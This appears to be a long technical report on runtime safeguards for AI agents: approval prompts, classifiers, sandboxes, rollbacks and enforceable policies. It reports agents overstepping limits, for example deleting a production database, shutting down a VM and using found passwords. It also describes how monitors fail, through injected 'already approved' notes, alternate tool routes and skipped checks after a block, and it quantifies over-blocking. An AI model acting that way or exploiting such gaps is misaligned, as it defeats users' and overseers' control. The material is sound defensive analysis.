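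Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job into two stages. The model first simulated the task step by step and listed everything it might need. It then checked whether each entry had a basis in the task and whether the file was sensitive. For models that tended to draft tight lists, this raised success on tasks with sensitive files by up to 15.8%, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested. The approach still depends on predicting the work, which is hardest for tasks like the failed migration, where the cause is unknown at the start.

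Even a perfect list of permissions goes out of date as the work proceeds. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes an agent that must carry a change from one code file into a second. It needs the second file for only part of the job, but a fixed list or an ordinary sandbox leaves the file available for the whole run. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access when the agent reaches that part and revokes it afterwards. The agent can request only permissions the rules already provide for, so a misleading note in the repository cannot create new ones. In the shop, the agent might get access to the copied orders while it reproduces the fault and lose that access before it goes online to download a library.

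## Approving actions and undoing them

An agent can misuse access even if it has that access only while it needs it, as Microsoft's agent did when it shut down a virtual machine it should have left running. Individual actions therefore need to be judged even when the permissions allow them. A runtime can have a person or a classifier judge the action, or it can run the action provisionally and judge its effects before they become permanent.

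### Asking a person

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic reports that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

An approval rate does not measure how carefully people review requests. If one request in 100 is harmful, a careful reviewer who rejects it and six harmless ones has the same 93% approval rate as a careless reviewer who rejects seven harmless requests and approves the harmful one. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests, so they are evidently willing to say no. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is seldom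 a reason to reject a command that runs the tests.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. That rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

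The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so engineers guarding their own production database might do better. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product that replaces the prompts. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. It also fits *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time. One refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusal.

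Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran without the user looking at each one, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

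A company can make approval prompts more useful by showing fewer of them. Claude Code's sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84% because commands inside it could run without permission. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) expects people to rubber-stamp requests if they must approve every action the runtime cannot undo. Metere proposes checking an agent's add-on instruction packages in advance, so that a person has to approve only the actions the check did not cover.

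Users can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works when an agent gradually drifts off course, but it is little help against a single request like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview in March, and it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

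According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read or search run without a check, as do edits to files in the project, since developers can review those through version control. A classifier checks almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Auto mode suspends any user-written rule that allows all Python programs to run, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

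The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore cannot talk the classifier into approving an action, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier also cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made the name up. A separate program scans tool results for injected instructions and warns the agent about them.

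When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user instead.

Anthropic's often-cited catch rate of about 83% is for overeager actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve, such as by using a password it happened to find. The test set held 52 such actions, taken from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The full system missed about nine of them, or 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%. The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

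The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated the user's words as permitting more than they did. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. The shop could easily run into this problem, because "fix the migration" might mean only repairing the file, or also applying it to the live database. Anthropic's log of agent mistakes includes attempted migrations against a production database.

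In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, and this rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed. The test commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about cases where the danger depends on what the user meant. Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

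Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its testers caught few dangerous commands when these were buried among routine ones, but an engineer at the shop who has to approve one migration a week can read it properly.

### Microsoft's rule for production changes

Microsoft currently lets Azure SRE Agent read production systems without asking, requires a person's approval for any change, and blocks deletions. In the shop, the agent could inspect the live tables, but an engineer would have to approve the repaired migration, and a command to drop the orders table would fail.

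The rule is easy to check, but it requires the same approval for very different changes, such as restarting a disposable test machine and restarting the one that takes customers' payments. It also protects only the routes it covers, and the mistaken shutdown went through a route that the approval policy never intercepted.

Microsoft wants to replace blanket approval with a guard that runs outside the agent and assesses three things together:

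- the operation, since restarting a machine is less drastic than shutting it down
- the target, since a test machine matters less than one that other services depend on
- the evidence, since a host that has been shown to be unresponsive is a better reason to act than a check that failed to run

Low-risk actions with current evidence would go ahead, while actions on critical targets or with weak evidence would wait for a person's approval. The guard could have stopped the mistaken shutdown because the evidence for it was incomplete. Detecting incomplete evidence would be harder for auto mode's classifier because it does not receive tool results.

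Under the plan, someone still has to make the difficult decisions about which targets are critical and what evidence is sufficient for each operation, and keep both lists up to date. Microsoft has published no error rates for the guard. It says the work already lets an incident or a failed deployment start an investigation with nobody in the chat, and that the investigation pauses when it needs a person's authority.

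Microsoft also limits who can approve actions. Several employees may share one agent, so a junior user could otherwise use it to do something they couldn't do themselves. Operators can manage the shared settings, but only administrators can approve high-privilege actions or delegate that power.

### Running the command before deciding

A person or classifier that sees only a command may not know what it will do in a particular workspace. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions stored in a project file called a Makefile. In one workspace, the cleaning step deletes only the build folder, which the next step recreates. In another, given the same request and command, it deletes the source code and the project's version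 history.

Their system, Caper, runs the command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the result.

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command in that container with the network switched off. A tracing program records which processes start, which files they read and change, and which connections they attempt. The agent does not see the output yet.
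3. It condenses the record into an effects report. This lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output and any reading of protected files such as stored passwords. For small text files, it includes the lines that changed.
4. A separate model, the approver, reads the user's task, the history, the command and the effects report. It decides whether the effects fall within what the user asked for.
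5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output, so the command has run only once. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In the first workspace, the report would list deleted build files, and the approver should allow the command. In the second, it would list the missing source code and history, which Caper could restore. Caper doesn't change the agent's model or tools, so it is a runtime control, although its decisions depend on a model's judgement.

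Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. The first, SABER, contains 682 command-line tasks in which naively carrying out a legitimate request causes harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. They built the second, YoloFS-Ext, in which a harmless-looking request runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks is paired with a safe task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table shows some of the results. The agent used the same model in all of them.

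| System | SABER: harmed | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: harmed | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

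Each of the six rival systems had a harmful outcome rate of at least 14.8% on SABER and at least 35.3% on YoloFS-Ext. The auto mode result comes from Anthropic's software with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so it tests the design more than the product customers use.

The safe twins show why observing effects helps. Without the effects report, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of them, because it leaned toward blocking but could not tell harmful tools from harmless ones. When a model predicted the effects from the code, harm on the dangerous tasks fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With observed effects, it blocked 1.0%. That figure counts only the command that completes the task, and the paper's totals imply that at least five of the 102 twins had a command blocked at some point.

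One test case closely resembles the shop's problem. A user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration command also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the approver blocked the command and Caper restored the tables. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

Along with its safety gains on SABER, Caper reduced the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%, and raised the share it declined or paused from 9.1% to 19.1%. Subtracting the reported outcomes leaves about a quarter of tasks with Caper that ended without harm, completion or a clear refusal, compared with about 14% without approval. Every SABER task contains a danger, so these figures do not show how much ordinary work Caper would prevent.

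The approver typically takes 3.2 seconds per decision, and the sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. With about ten decisions per task, the total delay is modest, at a little over half a minute. Model fees rise from $0.006 to $0.019 per task.

The tests favour Caper in some ways. The hidden harms in YoloFS-Ext are the kind that watching a command run will reveal. Wu and colleagues also corrected SABER's scoring rules after finding false alarms, though Caper still had the lowest rate of harm under the original rules, at 9.0% against at least 16.0% for the alternatives. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about Caper and could write a tool that detects the sandbox and does no harm there, or spread the damage over several harmless-looking commands. Caper also checks only shell commands, so it would not stop a direct edit that ruins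 a settings file.

### Staged files and held messages

Caper decides after every command. Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS, a file system for agents, to let the work continue and leave the final decision to the user. The agent sees its changes as if they had been made to the user's files, but YoloFS keeps them separate until the user accepts them, and the agent cannot accept them itself. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong.

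Ordinary version control does not offer the same protection. Git tracks only chosen files inside a project, often leaves out the sensitive ones, and keeps its history in a folder the agent can delete.

On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight. In the other three, it took the damage for normal behaviour, as when a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The user's own files were still safe because the changes were only staged. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS required an average of 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rates were almost the same.

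Wu and colleagues found that the agent is an unreliable judge of its own changes. It went back to an earlier state in 66 of their 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It never went back in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS, because Wu and colleagues scored the staged files before any user had reviewed them and rebuilt only the part of the system that the agent sees. Still, only the user's review can then catch what the agent missed, and reviewing can become tiring too. In one of Zhong and colleagues' speed tests, the final step accepted more than 100,000 files, more than anyone could inspect.

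A simpler design rolls back only when a command fails. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, describes a system that blocks a list of destructive commands, copies the workspace before other risky commands, and restores the copy if the command reports an error. It recovered from all 20 failures in a small test. However, harmful commands often succeed. If a migration drops the orders table without an error, and the command is not on the list, the system keeps the result. Copying a 250-megabyte workspace added 1.8 seconds to an installation that normally took 4.7, an increase of about 39%, although Yan reports 14.5%.

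None of these three systems can hold back a message until someone has judged the whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but together they could publish the key.

Cordon treats a task as one transaction, so either all of its effects take hold or none do. It makes file changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each step used. Before committing, it checks this record for problems such as a path from a secret to an unauthorised recipient. If the check fails, Cordon discards the file changes and cancels whatever is still in the outbox.

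Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, and it stopped the harmful effect in every one. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 in time. The team designed both the workflows and the stand-ins to study risks that build up over several steps, so the result shows that the mechanism works on such risks but not how common they are. When the testers approved every risky transaction, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. Each workflow needed one approval, so Cordon reduces the number of decisions but doesn't eliminate them. Restoring the files took about four milliseconds.

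### What a rollback can restore

Metere treats an action as reversible if the runtime can, by itself, restore everything the action changed. Whether an action qualifies depends on the route it takes as well as on the command. Deleting a file is reversible if the runtime holds a recent snapshot, but deleting the same file from another company's storage service is not.

The definition can be written with the state from the earlier model of an agent's step. Let *l* be the part of the state that the runtime can snapshot and restore, and let *x* be everything else, including other companies' systems and what other people have seen. An action changes (*l*, *x*) to (*l*′, *x*′), and a rollback then produces

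(*l*, *x*′)

The action is reversible exactly when *x*′ = *x*. However good the snapshot is, it restores only *l*.

A sent e-mail fails this test because the recipient has a copy. The sender can apologise or send a correction, but cannot make the recipient forget what it said.

A data leak cannot be undone either, for the same reason, and it can begin before anything leaves the company. Once a password appears in a command's output, it enters the agent's history, and restoring the files does not remove it. So Caper withholds output until the approver has decided, and YoloFS can ask the user before a command reads a sensitive file.

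Yan suggests compensating transactions, which are later actions that counteract earlier ones, for actions that a snapshot cannot undo. Writes to outside services can often be counteracted this way. If an agent rents a cloud server by mistake, the runtime can cancel the rental, and if the agent charges a customer twice, the shop can send a refund. But these transactions do not restore the old state. The server may already have processed data, and the customer's bank may have charged a fee. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, cannot be usefully counteracted.

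A runtime can keep an outside action reversible for longer by delaying it, as Cordon does. This works well for a notification at the end of a task, but less well when the agent needs the reply to continue, for example when it must create an account before configuring it. The runtime must then send the request early or supply a made-up reply. Wu and colleagues suggest a proxy that answers with placeholders, but an agent that plans around a placeholder may be wrong about the real service.

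Zhong and colleagues studied incidents and demonstrated attacks and found that 40% of the cases with a known outcome could not be fully recovered. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo. People are more likely to report disasters than small mishaps, so the share that can't be fully recovered is probably lower in everyday use. Many of the losses were of local files that had no backup, and a staged file system could have saved them. Snapshots could not have undone the leaks, which made up 17% of the cases.

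Once the shop's migration works on the copied orders, the separate service can run it on the live data in a transaction, if the database supports that. The service can cancel the transaction if any orders are missing. An engineer can review the exact migration and these results before the service commits it. After the commit, restoring the old snapshot would delete any new orders customers have placed.

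## What a runtime check can enforce, and at what price

The runtime can't stop a migration once the shop's service has committed it, or a payment or e-mail once it has gone through. Software has to check such actions beforehand, with information about what the agent has done so far but not about what it will do next. Theorists have worked out which rules this kind of check can guarantee. For other rules, the company has to accept some mistakes and can choose only which kind.

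### Violations that become visible

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about future steps or about other runs that might have happened. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation is visible at some finite point and cannot be put right by anything the program does afterward.

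Let *P* be the set of runs that obey the rule. *P* is a safety property if, for every run outside *P*, there is a number *n* such that no run with the same first *n* steps is in *P*.

One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, a monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. A ban on leaking information is harder to enforce. Whether a message gives away a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. Monitors meant to stop leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending, which also blocks harmless messages.

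A monitor can enforce even a safety property only if the program cannot alter the monitor and the monitor sees every relevant action. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. Microsoft had this problem when its agent could perform a blocked action through a different tool.

### A spending cap and a confirmation

Suppose the shop lets an agent pay refunds of up to $500 per customer per day. A gate tracks *s*, the total refunded to each customer that day. When the agent proposes a refund of *v*, the gate allows it if *s* + *v* ≤ 500 and adds *v* to *s*. A customer who has already received $450 that day can get another $40 but not another $60. No sequence of requests can exceed the cap, and the gate never blocks a refund that stays within it.

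The gate has to count refunds still under way. If it counted only completed payments, two refunds of $300 requested at the same moment would both go through. *LEANGUARD* avoids this by recording an action before it starts and reserving the amount until the outcome is known.

Suppose a rule requires every payment to be confirmed eventually. *What Can Be Enforced?* uses this example to show the limit of checks made before irreversible actions. An unconfirmed payment never visibly breaks the rule, because the confirmation could still come at any later step. But the gate must allow or block the payment when the agent proposes it. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the agent would have confirmed.

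In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that a monitor can enforce some rules of this kind if it can hold actions back. The monitor lets the program continue as if the payment had gone through, and releases the payment only when the confirmation arrives. Cordon's outbox works in a similar way and has the same limit, which Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge. A monitor cannot hold back an e-mail if the program needs the reply.

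Engineers can often get much of what they want by turning a rule about the future into a rule about order. In another of Schneider's examples, a seller who has taken payment may do nothing except deliver the service. The seller cannot move on to other business but could still stop altogether, so the customer has no guarantee of delivery. The shop's gate could likewise refuse a second payment until the agent has confirmed the first, which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed. A gate can require a backup before the migration but cannot make the agent check the orders afterwards, so that check belongs in the service.

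### The enforcement theorem

A gate that blocks everything never lets a violation through, so a useful definition of enforcement must also protect runs that obey the rule. Ligatti and colleagues call a monitor sound if every run it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves runs that already obey the rule. The theorem in *What Can Be Enforced?* requires both, with a strict version of transparency under which the gate may not block or change any action in an acceptable run.

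The gate in the theorem decides before each action. It knows which actions have already taken effect, what the agent now proposes, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list. The theorem assumes that these answers are always right, that at least one possible run obeys the rule, that nobody can take back an allowed action, and that blocking an action has no outside effect. A sound and transparent gate then exists if and only if

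- the rule is a safety property, and
- the gate's memory and tests are enough to tell, after every step, whether the run so far is still acceptable.

If both conditions hold, the gate tracks the run and blocks exactly the actions that would make it unacceptable. The proof of the converse assumes that a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Some run then breaks the rule even though, at every step, it could still have continued acceptably. Because the history at each step might belong to an acceptable run, transparency requires the gate to allow the next action, and so it allows the whole forbidden run. The paper also shows that this limit still holds if the gate can rewrite actions or decide at random.

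A company can use the theorem to check whether a rule is enforceable, but it may still have written the wrong rule. One basic test is whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a mistake might keep a rule from ever applying. The paper proves that no program can answer this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and can be tested for zero. A program can always answer it if the counters only go up, the rules compare them with fixed limits, and some further restrictions on how rules combine are met. Spending caps, rate limits and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission all fit within those restrictions, so a simple rule language is enough for many of the limits companies want.

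### Exact rules in practice

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Under one rule, the user must confirm before the agent transfers money to anyone who is not a family member. A program can check this condition exactly by looking the recipient up in a list. The language also allows conditions such as whether a message contains sensitive information. A rule with that condition looks just as precise, but someone or something has to judge the message, so the theorem's assumption of correct answers no longer holds.

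A runtime check can work well when its conditions are exact. *LEANGUARD* tested five models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The gate reduced the number of changes to records that broke the written rules from at least 33 to zero. Agents completed 70.9% of tasks when the gate's refusals came with an explanation, compared with 72.7% without a gate, a difference that could be due to chance. A computer-checked proof guarantees that the gate applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules match the company's policy. A language model drafted the rules from the policy text, and people corrected them.

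An exact check can even help an agent finish its work. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of a small model's failures on the same benchmark's airline tasks left the database in the wrong state without any error message. Adding four fixed checks raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same with new random seeds. Nearly all of the gain came from one check on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another of the four was right only 5% of the time. Each rule needs its own audit, because a program can apply a poor rule with perfect consistency.

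Rules that are exact but too strict can prevent an agent from doing most of its ordinary work. In a second test, *LEANGUARD* let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Agents completed about 75% of the telephone company's tasks, which rarely required changes, with or without the gate.

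The gate also stopped general shell commands, because it could not determine their effects. This is a serious limitation for a coding agent, which does much of its work through the shell. Exact rules for such an agent mostly have to apply at a lower level, where a command opens a file, connects to the network or queries a database.

### The frontier between false blocks and misses

Suppose a support agent writes to the shop's customers, and a gate has to stop messages that contain other people's private data. No list can identify all such messages, so the gate uses a classifier to detect warning signs. In the invented figures below, harmful messages usually show more warning signs than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap.

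| Warning signs | Share of harmful messages | Share of acceptable messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Some | 30% | 8% | 3.75 |
| None | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

If the gate blocks only messages with many signs, it misses 40% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the acceptable ones. If it also blocks messages with some signs, both rates are 10%. Blocking a random share of that middle group gives rates in between. For example, if the gate blocks each of those messages with a 50% chance, it misses 25% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 6% of the acceptable ones. It would have to block every message to miss no harmful ones.

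These points form a frontier, the lowest false-block rate that is possible at each miss rate. For information *I* and a permitted miss rate *β*,

*B*(*β*) = the smallest false-block rate of any rule that uses only *I* and misses at most *β*

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, the best rule is for the gate to start with the messages that have the highest ratio in the last column and work down until it reaches the permitted miss rate. No wrapper that uses the same information can do better. Adding a second threshold, or a program that combines several such rules, still produces a rule based on *I*, so the minimum already accounts for it.

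How well a check can perform depends on what *I* includes. A wrapper that sees only the number of warning signs cannot beat the best rule based on that number. A better model that reads the whole message might, because the message contains information that the count omits. New facts can help even more. *What Can Be Enforced?* tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted text. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When the context was included, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 15 and scored both calls the same in the other 108. Extra information improves the best possible rule, though a particular model may not use it well. Caper's sharp drop in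 false blocks also came from extra information, because the judge was shown a command's observed effects.

A check can also rely on relevant information that doesn't show whether the user authorised the action. Some gates measure how much an action depends on outside text, on the theory that an injected instruction will show up as a strong influence. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 cases in which the user authorises an action, such as a transfer to Alice, and a needed detail, such as the account number, comes either from the user or from a legitimate lookup. In all 24 cases, the same action looked more like an attack when the detail came from the lookup. A threshold strict enough to catch most unauthorised actions also flagged authorised ones. A threshold that flagged no authorised actions missed 62.5% of the unauthorised ones with one scoring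 model and 75% with another.

A company might set the threshold using known violations so that it can promise a low miss rate. *What Can Be Enforced?* tested this with 23 judge models, using 97 ordinary requests and 35 malicious ones. For a promised miss rate of 5%, every judge had to block everything, because at that rate the method needs at least 19 malicious examples to set the threshold, and each trial used only half of the 35. When the promised rate was raised to 10%, the paper's reference judge missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable requests.

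Such a promise also assumes that future violations will resemble the known ones, but an attacker will try to make them different. In the paper's tests, adding a short note saying that an administrator had already approved the request raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. The effect on the other three was unclear. This would not affect a refund cap, because the gate that enforces the cap never reads the note.

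### A thousand actions

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the gate misses 17% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the acceptable ones. The 17% is the miss rate Anthropic measured for auto mode on overeager actions, and the 1% is an assumption.

| | Proposed | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
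| Acceptable | 990 | 9.9 | 980.1 |

On average, 1.7 of the ten harmful actions get through. More than half of the actions the gate blocks are acceptable, because acceptable actions are so much more common. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. That risk may be tolerable if the harm is a badly edited file in a sandbox, but not if it is the loss of the orders table.

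False blocks have a similar effect on the agent's work. If 1% of acceptable actions are falsely blocked and the blocks are independent, a task of 200 acceptable actions finishes without a false block with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% would raise that to about 82%. In practice the errors probably cluster, because a classifier that blocks a command once will tend to block it every time. More tasks would then finish without a false block, while others would run into the same one repeatedly.

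The right balance depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, *L* the cost of letting a harmful action through, and *w* the cost of blocking an acceptable one. Looking at a single action in isolation, the gate should block when

*Lp* ≥ *w*(1 − *p*)

With *L* at $1,000,000 and *w* at $10, as in the earlier orders example, the threshold is again about one in 100,000. A classifier's output can rarely justify that much confidence that an action is harmless, so for the live orders the shop would block almost everything it could not check exactly.

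### What the agent does after a block

The calculation so far treats the agent's proposals as fixed. But a refusal changes what the agent tries next, so the gate's decisions affect which actions it has to check later.

*What Can Be Enforced?* shows with a simple example why recordings cannot capture this. Two agents behave identically when no gate is present, and a judge gives their actions identical scores. After a block, one of them proposes only harmless actions, while the other may propose a new violation. The second agent needs more intervention to keep it safe, but no recording made without a gate could reveal the difference. The paper adds this effect to the blocking rule:

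*Lp* − *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ Γ

Γ is the expected future loss after blocking an action minus the expected future loss after allowing it. If blocking tends to push the agent towards riskier routes, Γ is positive and blocking requires a stronger justification.

The paper then reports tests of the gate on an agent that used a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The agent worked on banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while exposed to injected text meant to redirect it. Each condition had 949 runs. The strict gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge with a low threshold for blocking, and the light gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold.

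| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Light | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped most of the attacks, but only by blocking more than three-quarters of all calls. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The light gate's effect on attacks could have been due to chance.

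A second experiment ran the same 389 combinations of task and attack with no gate, with the strict gate and with the light gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, and five succeeded only when it was present. For the light gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. The paper takes the attacks that succeeded only under a gate as proof that blocking sends some agents into attacks they would otherwise have avoided. That is plausible, but some of these cases may be noise, because the model service did not give perfectly repeatable results. With no gate, the same combinations produced 45 successful attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the second.

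Ahad and colleagues ran a gate called AttriGuard on 14 tasks and tracked how the tasks ended after individual blocks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised result occurred in two of 70 runs with the gate and 17 of 70 without it. The gate blocked 13 of the unauthorised actions they were tracking, and in 12 of those cases the agent then did what the user had authorised. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and none of those runs ended with the authorised result. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a false block can make the whole task fail rather than delay it by a few seconds.

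They also found a fault that testing decisions in isolation would have missed. In the version they used, the gate could skip its usual check on the agent's next calls after a block. Of 168 privileged calls in the runs with the gate, 18 went through unchecked this way.

### When a rule can replace a judgement

Exact limits are the strongest part of the case for a safe runtime. If the refund cap is correct and covers every route to the money, it holds for a careless agent and for a brilliant one, so the shop has no need to weaken the agent to protect that money. Where the gate has to judge, the agent's own behaviour still matters. The expected number of harmful actions that get through is

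*N* × *q* × *β*

for *N* proposed actions, a share *q* of harmful ones and a miss rate *β*. If better training halved the harmful actions in the earlier example from ten to five, the number getting through would fall from 1.7 to 0.85 and the gate would not need to block any more acceptable actions. Restricting the agent can have the same benefit, provided that it really does lower *q*. A weaker model that makes more mistakes could raise it.

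A company can sometimes avoid the judgement by choosing a stricter rule that a program can check. The shop could forbid its coding agent to send anything to an address outside the company, whatever the message contains. This would rarely hinder the agent, because repairing a migration seldom requires writing to anyone outside. The same rule would stop the support agent from doing its job, since it writes to new customers every day. The shop could instead let that agent read only the records of the customer it is answering, so it can't leak anyone else's data.

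The migration requires both a judgement and an exact check. The engineer has to judge whether the new file does what the developers intended, because no exact rule can establish that. The service can then compute a short code from the file's contents and refuse to run any file that doesn't match the version the engineer approved.

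## What the choice does to usefulness in high-stakes software work

A service that runs only approved files protects the shop's orders, but the shop uses an agent to save its engineers work. Whether it does so depends on what the shop measures:

- tasks completed, meaning results that pass an independent check
- interruptions, when the agent stops and waits for a person
- false blocks, which some studies call false denials
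- delay from checks, retries and waiting
- work left to people, including approvals, repairs and whatever the agent did not finish

A runtime that requires fewer approvals can still take up more of engineers' time if its agent finishes fewer tasks. Suppose one runtime requires ten approvals per task and its agent finishes 70 of 100 tasks, while a stricter one requires a single approval per task and its agent finishes 60. If an approval takes 30 seconds and an unfinished task takes an engineer two hours, the first runtime uses about 68 hours of engineers' time and the second about 81.

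### Fewer prompts and fewer stops

Vendors mostly publish figures on interruptions. Anthropic, for example, reports an 84% fall in permission prompts with Claude Code's sandbox. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, February 2026) reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

Neither company explains how it got its figure or says whether agents finished as many tasks in the sandbox. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that Anthropic's sandbox is better. About a third of Cursor's requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox, and those users and tasks may differ from the rest. Both companies compare a sandboxed agent with an unsandboxed one, not with a weaker agent or one with fewer tools. The figures therefore support sandboxes as a way to reduce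 interruptions, but they are little evidence about the effects of restricting the agent.

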